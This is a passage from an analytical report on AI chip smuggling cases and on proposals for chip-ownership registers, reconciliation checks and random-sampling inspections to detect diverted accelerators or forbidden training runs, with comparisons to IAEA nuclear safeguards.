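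Either most smuggling has not led to a prosecution, or Epoch's estimate is too high. Estimates also depend heavily on how they count disputed cases such as Megaspeed. At the same price, its imports would amount to about 130,000 H100s, more than all the chips in the four prosecutions combined. An estimate that treated all of them as smuggled would be far higher than one that treated them as rented out from declared data centres.

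### Should the sellers have noticed?

US officials argue that Nvidia missed a warning sign in the Super Micro case. Engadget identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. The officials say OBON's purchases needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which the company did not have. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres in total, so a new site of that size would have been easy to notice.

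The estimate of 100 megawatts is reasonable. At the Earthmade price, $2.5 billion buys about 71,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, plus 50% for cooling and other components, they would draw about 75 megawatts, and newer chips use more power.

Nvidia rejects the idea that a buyer must already have somewhere to put its servers. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company argues that a start-up can borrow against its servers, which helps it raise money and secure data-centre space. It also says that US companies follow the law as it stands, and prosecutors have never accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

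Nvidia's argument is somewhat convincing when a buyer places an order, because a rule that refused every buyer without a finished data centre would exclude honest new companies. It becomes less convincing as time passes and purchases grow. A company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of servers over two years should be able to show a lease, a power contract or a building under construction. An honest buyer has good reason to install servers quickly, because they earn nothing in storage and lose value as newer models come out.

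Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI policy at the State Department, said he had never received a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving Chinese customers. Megaspeed raised similar doubts because its imports exceeded its declared data-centre capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed. Unlike OBON, Megaspeed had a large rental business, and some of its chips may have been in others' data centres.

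Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with trying to buy restricted chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said that the group had failed its checks several times and received no GPUs from Nvidia. The case shows that Nvidia can turn away some suspicious buyers, though buyers who get past its checks are less likely to become known.

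Inspectors may also have a reason to overlook problems. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often left these inspections to local salespeople, who benefit from further sales. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. By December 2026, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, a much less targeted measure than checking each buyer.

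### Which records failed?

The table compares the main criminal cases. Megaspeed is absent because nobody has yet shown that any of its records was false. In every case, the stated buyer or user allegedly concealed the real one with the help of false paperwork. Only the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases involve staged inspections, and in both someone was checking the servers after the sale. None of the allegations involves changing an identifier inside a chip, perhaps because nobody was checking those identifiers.

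| Case | Buyer identity | Paperwork | Label | Physical count | Evidence against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | False description of GPUs | No failure alleged | No count reported | Payments from Hong Kong and China; phone messages |
| Earthmade (alleged) | Users in Malaysia and Singapore | False end-user documents | No failure alleged | No count reported | Bank records; email about 27 servers |
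| Gatekeeper: Hsu (guilty plea) | Texas shell company | False goods and recipients | No failure alleged | No count reported | Stopped shipment; payments from China |
| Gatekeeper: Gong and Yuan (alleged) | Straw buyers | "Generic computer parts" | Invented SANDKYAN brand | No count reported | Undercover agent at the warehouse |
| Super Micro (one guilty plea, two defendants contesting or at large) | Southeast Asian pass-through company | False documents to the manufacturer | Real serial numbers on dummies | Dummies in place of missing servers | Surveillance video |
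| Taiwan (alleged) | Supposed data-centre operator | Forged documents | No failure alleged | Staged audit | Other servers seized at the border |

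## How would a record of every chip's owners work?

The smuggling cases produced many documents, but each covered only one sale or one leg of a journey. Earthmade's packing list, for example, covered the journey only as far as Kuala Lumpur. A record of owners would combine such documents into a single history for each chip, from the factory to its present owner. Every company along the way would report what it received and what it passed on, and a verifier could compare the reports. BIS does not yet keep such a record, so the designs described here are proposals.

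### From wafer to owner

An accelerator starts as a rectangle on a silicon wafer, a disc usually 300 millimetres across. A wafer has enough area for at most 86 chips the size of the H200's (814 square millimetres), but it yields fewer because rectangles don't fill a circle and some chips are faulty. One plant cuts, or dices, the wafer into separate chips, and another packages each working chip with its memory. The finished accelerator goes onto a circuit board, and a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro typically puts eight accelerators in one server.

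Some servers go straight to the final customer and others pass through distributors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, there are only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to final customers and instead supply a much larger number of small resellers around the world.

Under Shavit's rule, whoever last held a missing chip is responsible for it. For the rule to work, the sender and the receiver should both sign at each handover, and the sender should stay responsible until the receiver has signed. A carrier that signs for a shipment also becomes a holder. The table applies the rule to the whole route. Shavit covers wafers, cut chips and final owners, and the rows for boards, servers and resellers extend the rule to them.

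| Handover | What both companies record | Who answers until the receiver signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory to dicing plant | Number of wafers, and of chips on each | Chip factory |
| Dicing plant to packaging plant | Number of working and rejected chips | Dicing plant |
| Packaging plant to board maker | Identifier of each finished chip | Packaging plant |
| Board maker to server builder | Chip identifiers linked to each board's serial number | Board maker |
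| Server builder to distributor | Board numbers linked to each server's serial number | Server builder |
| Distributor to reseller | Server serial numbers and delivery address | Distributor |
| Reseller to owner | New owner, and the address where the servers will run | Reseller |

The record must link each chip to its board and server because an invoice may list one serial number for a machine with eight accelerators. If a technician replaces a faulty board and nobody updates the record, the server's entry will list a chip that is no longer there.

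Chipmakers have their own reasons to keep some of these records. In a talk summarised in *Silicon Provenance* (2026), published by the chip industry association SEMI, Prabhu Jayanna of the chipmaker AMD argued that every major step from wafer to distribution should leave a secure record, checked by outside auditors. The talk was mainly about counterfeits and tampering, and it described a goal more than current practice. Most makers of AI chips already give them serial numbers, according to *OHGOOD: A Coordination Body for Compute Governance*. Recording what happens after a chip leaves its maker will probably be harder.

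### Four designs for a register

Shavit's directory starts at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the manufacturing generations used for efficient training chips. Monitors could count these plants' output, for instance by filming key machines continuously. Dicing and packaging plants are more numerous, so Shavit wants secure transport between them. The final owner would have to report any later resale or damage. If an owner loses many chips, or says they were destroyed beyond recognition, the verifier can investigate whether the owner is lying.

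Later proposals keep the basic idea but differ on who holds the data and which chips count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a register run by the United States and its allies. The register could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A second phase would add a chain of custody and random audits of suppliers, from factories to data centres. Most of the known smuggling involved smaller buyers and middlemen, whose resales would not appear in the register until the second phase.

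*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new international body to hold the records. Its database would list each chip's owner, location and declared purpose. Certified outside auditors would visit large data centres and compare the entries with usage logs, and customs officers would seize undeclared chips at the border.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) proposes a smaller system that BIS could run by itself. Its draft rule requires the previous owner to report a transfer by the end of the following month. The previous owner must give each item's serial number, new owner and new location, and say whether the item is lost. Grunewald and Fist based the text on an existing reporting rule for thermal cameras.

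| Proposal | Who holds the data | Which chips it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A group of governments, in a directory that all sides trust | Data-centre accelerators |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | The most advanced AI chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A new international body | All accelerators above a performance threshold |
| Grunewald and Fist | BIS | Hardware under control number 4A090, when more than 100 items change owner or place within three months and a foreign party or place is involved |

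Shavit leaves out gaming cards to avoid monitoring people's personal computers. The exemption would also leave out the cluster of 31,000 RTX 5090s in the earlier GPT-4 estimate. A performance threshold could include the fastest gaming cards, but the register would then have to track a great many ordinary gamers.

The 100-item threshold in the BIS proposal is high. Control number 4A090 covers computers that contain AI chips, so an eight-GPU server might count as one item. A reseller could then move 100 servers every three months, or 3,200 GPUs a year, without reporting any of them. A ninety-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about that many H100s. The 27 servers in the Earthmade order would also have been exempt if the company had shipped nothing else that quarter. Counting GPUs instead of servers would limit each reseller to 400 unreported GPUs a year.

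The record would not cover purchases inside the United States. Hao Global, the Texas shell company in the Gatekeeper case, bought its chips from a supplier in North Carolina, so the first report would have had to come from the smuggler. Grunewald and Fist expect foreign resellers to comply because BIS can fine them and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them. These penalties should work on a reseller that wants to stay in business, but less well on a shell company that plans to disappear. Requiring reports of domestic sales would help, because the shell company would then be on record as the owner and a verifier could ask to see the chips.

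Analysts also disagree about how far US law can reach. Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, considers registration at manufacture fairly easy, since Nvidia and AMD have more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips. But it found no US precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It thinks this would require drastically expanding the rules that apply US controls to foreign-made goods, and that allies would object. Grunewald and Fist believe BIS could introduce their version under its existing powers. Avellar and Grunewald's account of the law partly supports this view. They write that US controls still apply to goods after they leave the country, so foreign resellers are already liable for illegal sales. But BIS would depend on foreign governments for access to the resellers' records.

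### Tracing a sample through the paperwork

A verifier can start with the records companies already keep. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking exported chips at random and following each one through the documents of every company that handled it. Certifiers of sustainable commodities trace goods in a similar way.

Suppose the sample includes a GPU in one of 50 servers that a California company sold to a data centre in Malaysia. The auditor first checks whether the sale was authorised. The licence, purchase order, commercial invoice, export filing and the buyer's statement of end use should all show the same parties, quantity and destination. The auditor then checks whether the servers moved as declared. The bill of lading, or the air waybill if the servers went by plane, describes the cargo and names the parties. The carrier's tracking data shows the route, and the data centre's receiving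 log shows what arrived. If the invoice lists 50 servers and the receiving log only 42, the auditor has to trace the other eight.

Much of this is routine comparison, and Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do it on an online platform run by BIS. But they rate documentation checks as low in effectiveness. Companies can forge documents or hide their real owners behind other companies, so the method works mainly against unsophisticated smugglers.

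Agreement between documents is weak evidence if they all come from people in the same scheme. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are the buyer's own statements, and a buyer who plans to divert goods will not admit it. In the cases above, payments from China often revealed more than the sales papers. Comparing documents is a stronger check when at least one comes from somebody with no stake in the sale, such as a carrier or a bank.

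Resale is a larger problem. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they know that it intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. But they have no general duty to track a chip through later sales, and tracing every chip through a worldwide network of small resellers would be unworkable. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit the check to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. This excludes resales, which are the easiest sales to hide.

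BIS has begun to ask exporters for more information up front. According to Mayer Brown (2026), exporters must now describe the physical security at the place that receives the chips and identify their customers' end users in China, Russia and six other countries, with names, addresses, owners and any intermediaries. These details give an auditor more to compare, though customers still supply much of the information.

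Someone also has to check the documents. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found regulators were not consistently checking where controlled exports to China ended up. Grunewald and Fist counted only six US export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. With so few officers, BIS needs a way to pick out suspicious shipments.

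### Balancing the books for 10,000 chips

A register can do this by reconciliation, comparing what each company reports sending with what the next reports receiving. Suppose a packaging plant finishes 10,000 accelerators in one quarter, and later companies in the supply chain report the following numbers.

| Company | Made or received | Passed on | In stock | Scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant | 10,000 | 9,500 | 350 | 150 |
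| Server builders | 9,500 | 9,000 | 450 | 50 |
| Distributor | 2,600 | 2,480 | 120 | 0 |
| Resellers | 2,400 | 2,300 | 100 | 0 |

The server builders sent 6,400 chips straight to data centres and 2,600 to the distributor. With the 2,300 that the resellers sold, final owners should have 8,700. Another 1,020 are in stock and 200 are scrap. The balance is:

chips made = chips with owners + stock + scrap + unexplained

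10,000 = 8,700 + 1,020 + 200 + 80

Each company's own figures add up, so an auditor who visited only one of them would find nothing wrong. But the distributor reports sending 2,480 chips, and the resellers report receiving only 2,400. The missing 80 would fill ten servers, and the identifiers show which ten. The verifier then asks for the delivery papers. If a reseller signed for the servers, it has to explain why it left them out of its report. If only the carrier signed, the carrier has to account for them. If nobody signed, the distributor is still responsible.

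The balance exposes false entries when an honest company's report contradicts them. Matching chip identifiers as well as totals exposes more of them. A reseller might replace the 80 missing chips in its report with 80 that the packaging plant had already scrapped. The totals would agree, but the identifiers would show the same chips as both scrapped and sold. Matching identifiers would also reveal when two owners claimed the same chip.

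The records will still balance if both sides of a sale report the same false information. A reseller and a shell company can both report a sale between them when the chips actually went to someone else. An owner can also sell chips secretly and keep reporting them as its own, which is what the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to hide. To detect the missing chips, an inspector has to ask the listed owner to produce them, using sampling to decide how many to request.

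A false report of scrap is harder to disprove because the chip is supposed to be gone. A dicing plant might declare some working chips faulty and sell them. Data centres also discard chips regularly, and Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide estimate failed at that rate, owners would honestly write off about 91,000 a year. That is 28 times the 3,250 H100s needed for a ninety-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A few thousand false reports from different owners could therefore easily go unnoticed, and Shavit's investigations of mass losses would not find them if each owner reported only a few. One remedy would be to make owners hand in dead chips before the chips come off the register.

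A larger register also has to be more accurate. In the example, 0.8 per cent of the chips are unexplained. The same share of 20.2 million chips worldwide would be about 160,000, enough for almost fifty forbidden runs of 3,250 chips each at once. To keep the worldwide gap below 3,250, no more than one chip in about 6,200 could be unaccounted for. A less accurate register would still be useful to BIS, because each gap is a lead, but a treaty body would struggle to conclude from it that nobody had enough missing chips for a forbidden run.

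### A central database or a shared ledger?

In a central database, one organisation stores the entries, corrects mistakes and decides who may see them. This suits BIS, which mainly has to trust itself, and keeps companies' purchases secret from their competitors. But the operator, or a hacker with the operator's access, could rewrite an old entry without anyone noticing. Under a treaty between the United States and China, neither government would likely accept a database that only the other controlled.

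A shared ledger makes secret changes much harder. Several parties hold copies, and each new entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The other parties can find the alteration by comparing copies. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest such a ledger for batches of wafers, possibly using a blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

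Sharing full copies would reveal who owns how many chips, which companies and governments may want to keep secret. A compromise is to keep the data in one place and publish only a fingerprint of the whole database every day. Outsiders could then detect later changes without seeing the entries.

Neither design can show whether an entry was true when somebody made it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A ledger at TSMC could have recorded the right number of chips and still listed a front company as the customer. Digital signatures would show who made the entry, which helps to assign blame later. To prevent the false entry, someone would have to find out who was behind the customer before TSMC delivered the chips.

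For export controls, a ledger adds little to a well-run central database. The known smugglers deceived people about customers and goods, and none of them is accused of altering government records. A ledger is more useful between governments that suspect each other of altering records.

### How well has nuclear accounting worked?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept this kind of record for uranium and plutonium for decades, tracking the material from production through storage and use. Al Ramiah and colleagues list two main successes: the IAEA identified discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s.

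The North Korean case shows that other evidence can contradict even a government's false declaration. But detection did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and going on to build nuclear weapons.

The IAEA's most important failure was in Iraq, where it missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities. It later began to combine inspections with a much wider range of information about each country, and it now uses satellite images and environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared work.

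Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, some of which is powder or liquid that inspectors can only measure approximately. The number of chips on record should exactly match the number counted. But companies make millions of accelerators a year, which are easy to carry and have many ordinary uses. The IAEA also has treaty rights to enter facilities, while BIS often needs a foreign government's cooperation. Experience with nuclear safeguards supports using a register to check declared chips, as long as somebody also searches for undeclared ones.

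### Chips the register would miss

A new register would have to start with an inventory of the chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that owners declare their chips and inspectors visit to confirm the numbers. Cameras could then help ensure the chips stay in their data centres. The proposal prioritises tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to detect and developers can increasingly spread a training run across several.

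Sales records would help identify the large owners, since Epoch AI has already traced most of the chips in its estimate to a company. But someone who bought smuggled chips has little reason to declare them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose restricting firmware updates and other services for owners who don't comply. This would pressure an ordinary company that had neglected its paperwork, but a buyer of smuggled chips may already manage without the chipmaker's support.

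Shavit expects old chips to matter less as new ones become faster, but this takes time. About 10,000 A100s can still do the work of the 3,250 H100s in the earlier example. The delay is a reason to start registration early and include more chips than seem necessary. *OHGOOD* argues that a chip is easy to remove from a register later but hard to trace if it was never registered.

Factories outside the system would keep making unregistered chips. A register run by the United States and its allies would not include the AI chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes. This gap matters little to BIS when it is looking for diverted Nvidia chips, but a treaty body could not ignore Huawei's chips, because IAPS expected them to supply far more computing than stockpiled gaming cards.

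Shavit suggests that countries could detect each other's new chip factories by monitoring sales of lithography machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track other specialised supplies, such as the masks that carry a chip's pattern and the equipment for making high-bandwidth memory. These methods could show that a factory exists and give a rough idea of its capacity. For an exact count, China would have to let monitors into its plants, and the United States and Taiwan would probably have to accept the same.

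## How many chips must be sampled to catch a diversion?

Asking owners to produce every registered chip would be slow and expensive, but a small random sample is often enough. If 1 per cent of the chips on a register are missing, checking a few hundred will usually turn up at least one missing chip, even if the register lists millions. Smaller losses take many more checks to detect, and sampling a register can't find chips that aren't on it.

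### The basic rule

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are gone. A random check then has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. Two checks both find nothing wrong with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and n checks find nothing wrong with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. In general, if a share q of the listed chips is missing, the chance P that n random checks find at least one missing chip is:

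P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Rearranging this gives the number of checks needed for a chosen P:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a diversion, an inspector needs about 299 checks if 1 per cent of the chips are missing and about 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. Dividing 3 by the missing share gives almost the same answers. The formula allows the same chip to be checked twice, and ruling out repeats lowers the figures to about 298 and 2,950.

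The length of the list hardly affects the number of checks needed if the missing share stays the same. But a verifier usually worries about a fixed number of missing chips, which is a smaller share of a longer list. Detecting a loss of 3,250 H100s, enough for a ninety-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP, takes 91 checks on a list of 100,000 chips and about 18,600 on a list of all 20.2 million chips in the worldwide estimate.

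If 299 checks find nothing, chips may still be missing. The result means only that a loss of 1 per cent or more would have shown up at least 95 per cent of the time. NAPPO, the plant protection organisation for North America, likewise says of inspecting cargo for pests that sampling can show that an infestation is below a chosen level, but never that there are no pests.

A register kept honestly also contains mistakes. If 0.5 per cent of its entries are wrong for harmless reasons, such as an unrecorded repair, 299 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one such error. A missing chip is therefore a reason to investigate, and the verifier needs time to follow up each one.

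### When inspectors can mistake a fake for the real chip

The basic rule assumes that an inspector always recognises a problem. Let d be the chance that a check on a missing or fake chip reveals it. Each random check then succeeds with probability d × q, and the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − dq)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing and a check has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a missing chip (d = 0.5), a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion takes about 598 checks, twice as many as when d is 1. Dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case could reduce d to 0.5 or lower.

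Doubling the sample works only if the inspector has a separate chance of spotting each fake. A smuggler who makes 1,000 identical dummies may fool the inspector with all of them or none. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspector's test can't recognise them, no number of checks will raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent. A better test then helps more than a larger sample, which supports Avellar and Grunewald's suggestion to screen chips by serial number and confirm with attestation.

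### What routine sampling would catch

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied the basic rule to export controls. It estimated that about a million controlled chips were then abroad. Its target was a 90 per cent chance of noticing if 10,000 of them had disappeared, which takes about 229 checks. Repeating them every six months comes to about 460 a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. BIS already makes about 1,500 checks a year on exports of all kinds, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, so the number of checks isn't the main obstacle.

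A threshold of 10,000 lost chips is high for a treaty body, because it is three times the number needed for the 10²⁵ FLOP run. Lowering it to 3,250 would require about 1,400 checks a year for the same million chips.

Sampling would miss most small diversions. The 27 servers in the Earthmade order would hold 216 GPUs at eight per server. If one chip in 2,000 were checked each year, the chance of selecting any of those GPUs within a year would be about 10 per cent. The Super Micro shipments may have contained around 14,500 GPUs, so the same programme would almost certainly have selected at least one within a year, but someone would still have had to recognise the dummy to detect the diversion.

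Smuggling as a whole has probably been large enough for modest samples to detect. Epoch AI counts allegations of almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and says the true total could be higher or lower. Grunewald and Fist give a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's total and the median estimate are roughly 1.5 and 0.7 per cent of the 20.2 million chips worldwide, although H100-equivalents and chips are different units. If a register had listed all 20.2 million chips under their lawful owners, between 200 and 430 good checks would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. BIS could carry out that many checks, but it has no such register.

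### Catching a chip used in a forbidden training run

Under a limit on training, every chip can be in the right place and still have been used in a forbidden run. In Shavit's proposal, each chip saves fingerprints of model weights, called weight snapshots, at random moments. An inspector would look for evidence of a forbidden run in these snapshots.

To work out how many chips the inspector must check, Shavit uses these quantities:

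- H is the size of the run the verifier wants to catch, in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- C is the number of chips on the list.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days. The verifier draws a new sample in each period.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.
- s is the number of chips the verifier checks in each monitoring period.
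- p is the chance of catching the run that the verifier requires.

The formula needs deriving afresh because Shavit's main text and appendix give different versions. In T days one chip performs at most aT FLOP, so the run needs at least H ÷ (aT) chips. Their share of the list is:

q = H ÷ (aTC)

A chip from the run is useful as evidence only if it saved a snapshot. Since snapshots come at random, the chance that a chip saves none during a monitoring period is e^(−f × T_m), where e is about 2.718. The chance that it saves at least one is:

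w = 1 − e^(−f × T_m)

A random check therefore finds evidence with probability q × w, just as it found a fake with probability d × q. The run lasts for T ÷ T_m monitoring periods, with s checks in each, so every check misses with probability (1 − qw)^(s × T ÷ T_m). The verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives:

s ≥ (T_m ÷ T) × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − qw)

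This matches the main text. The appendix starts with T instead of T_m in the exponent and ends with "≤" instead of "≥". T_m is the more cautious choice because a chip checked early in a long run has had less time to save a snapshot. The sign must be "≥" because a verifier who makes fewer checks has a smaller chance of catching the run.

Shavit's table applies the formula to runs of different sizes. For GPT-3, H is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 at a full 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a thirty-day run needs 121 chips, or 0.12 per cent of a list of 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in thirty days. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors must then make about 2,000 checks every thirty days, or 24,300 a year, which is almost a quarter of the list. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP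 needs over thirty times as many chips, so Shavit's figure for it is only 771 checks a year.

A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped before reaching the limit. The formula therefore gives enough checks to catch only a run that continues to at least 2H. To catch a run of GPT-3's size before it passes the limit, the verifier has to put half that size into the formula, which doubles the number of checks to about 48,700 a year.

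Slowing the run down would barely help the owner avoid detection. A run that takes ten times as long needs a tenth of the chips, but the verifier draws ten times as many samples while it lasts. Shavit calculates that slowing the run reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because more chips then hold evidence of the run. Inefficient training makes detection easier for the same reason. At 40 per cent utilisation, the GPT-3 run needs 2.5 times as many chips, and about 9,700 checks a year would be enough.

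### Would 232 inspectors be enough?

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within thirty days of its end. Each inspector would make 1,000 checks a year, for a total of about 232,000. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

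The worldwide estimate of 20.2 million chips is already twice what Shavit assumed. The table shows how the result changes with the number of chips, their speed and when the verifier wants to catch the run.

| Chips worldwide | Speed of each chip | Catches runs that reach | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (Shavit) | 3 × H100 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 232 |
| 20.2 million | H100 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 160 |
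| 20.2 million | 3 × H100 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 470 |
| 20.2 million | 3 × H100 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 940 |

Faster chips make a diversion harder to catch because a forbidden run needs fewer of them. A cheater would probably use the fastest chips available, so it is safer to plan from the lower rows. A major treaty could afford even 940 inspectors, but the number needed will keep rising as companies install more and faster chips.

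The workload of 1,000 chips a year is a guess. It amounts to four or five chips per working day, and CNAS assumed the same yearly capacity for an employee who would spend less than ten minutes on each chip. But CNAS's employee would only check a chip's identity and look for tampering, while Shavit's inspectors would also have to read the snapshots. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing the snapshots with training records, and it assumes that every chip in the world saves snapshots, which today's chips don't do.

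### Choosing sites as well as chips

Whether the missing chips all came from one building doesn't affect the chance of catching the diversion if inspectors draw individual chips from the whole list, but it affects that chance greatly if they save travel by checking many chips at a few sites.

Imagine 100 data centres with 1,000 chips each. If every centre has lost ten chips, inspectors who visit five centres and check 60 chips at each have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a loss. If one centre has lost all its chips and the others none, inspectors who visit five have only a 5 per cent chance of including it. They would have to visit 95 centres to reach 95 per cent, though checking one chip at each would be enough. Drawing 299 chips at random from the whole list would also send them to about 95 centres on average.

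Inspectors can check more chips per visit by counting whole servers. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of any one chip within six months, provided that inspectors visit larger sites more often. This is much harder than finding any one of 10,000 missing chips. If each inspection covered a single chip, the 420 inspections in six months would have only a 0.04 per cent chance of including the diverted one. The estimate relies on inspectors counting all the servers at a site and examining a few closely. To cover 95 per cent of a million chips, each visit must cover at least 2,260 on average. The estimate therefore depends on an accurate count, which dummy servers are meant to prevent.

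Verifiers can also check riskier owners more often. Suppose established cloud companies hold 90,000 of the 100,000 chips, and new companies and resellers hold the rest. The table compares two ways of dividing 299 checks between these groups, showing the smallest loss in each group that the checks would detect with 95 per cent probability.

| Owners | Checks in proportion to chips | Smallest loss found | Checks split evenly | Smallest loss found |
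|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established companies (90,000 chips) | 269 | 1,000 | 149 | 1,790 |
| New companies and resellers (10,000 chips) | 30 | 950 | 150 | 200 |

The even split makes it much harder to divert chips through new companies, but diversion through established ones becomes more likely to go undetected. This is a sensible choice for BIS, because most known smuggling schemes used obscure or newly active buyers. A treaty body would have less reason to make it, because the companies with the most chips are also the most able to carry out a forbidden run.

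A group exempt from checks becomes the obvious place to cheat. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while they remain a small part of the market. But 407 purchases of eight chips would be enough to supply 3,250, so the verifier would have to watch for many small orders that trace back to the same buyer.

### Pooled chips and advance warning

Several owners can pool small numbers of chips so that none of them stands out. If one company with 10,000 chips puts 3,250 of them into a forbidden run, eight checks there have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. If 50 companies of that size contribute 65 chips each instead, eight checks at any one of them have only a 5 per cent chance.

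Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one. A sample of 460 chips from the combined list of 500,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including a chip from the run in either case, and requires only about nine checks per company. This matters most under a treaty, because a government could order its companies to take part. But a worldwide list is very long, so Shavit expects the method to work only for the largest runs.

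Advance warning can defeat even a large sample. An owner that has sold 1,000 of its 100,000 chips can expect a sample of 299 to include about three of them. If the owner learns the sampled serial numbers early enough, it needs to borrow back only those three. CNAS therefore proposes a new draw every two weeks with very little notice, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send in a chip. According to Baker, many countries have agreed to admit nuclear inspectors at two hours' notice, down from the 24 hours previously required.

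An owner could also claim that it had just shipped the requested chip elsewhere. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum time before sending them on, so that this excuse doesn't work. The verifier must also be willing to draw the same chip again, or an owner could safely sell each chip as soon as it had passed.

### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly enough nuclear material to make a bomb. It then calculates how many items a state would have to tamper with to collect that much. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency bases its sample size on the probability of finding at least one of those items.

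Suppose a store holds 400 fuel assemblies, each with 15 kilograms of uranium-235. The significant quantity for this kind of fuel is 75 kilograms, so a state would need to take five assemblies. The usual approximation for N items, D of them defective, is:

n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1 ÷ D))

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, this gives 181 assemblies, and the exact calculation gives 180. Krieger and Burr show that the exact method saves at most three samples in cases relevant to safeguards.

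Nuclear inspectors in this example have to check almost half the store because a few items contain enough material for a bomb. A large training run takes thousands of chips, so a verifier can check a much smaller share of the chips on its list. This advantage will shrink as chips become faster. If each chip were three times as fast as an H100, about 1,080 could do the work of 3,250 H100s, and detecting the loss of that many from a list of 100,000 would take 276 checks instead of 91.

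Items of different sizes complicate the calculation. The IAEA assumes that a state would take all the material from as few items as possible, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when some items in a group contain more than others. A list of chips that mixes old and new models poses a similar problem. A verifier could sample each model separately and base the number of checks on how many chips of that model a forbidden run would need.

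IAEA inspectors also use sampling plans with a high chance of detection before spent fuel goes into dry storage casks, because they can't easily reach it afterwards. The same approach would suit chips that owners are about to scrap.

### Chips that are not on the list

All these calculations assume that the list of chips is complete. If a factory makes 10,000 chips and registers 9,900, an inspector could check every chip on the list and find nothing wrong.

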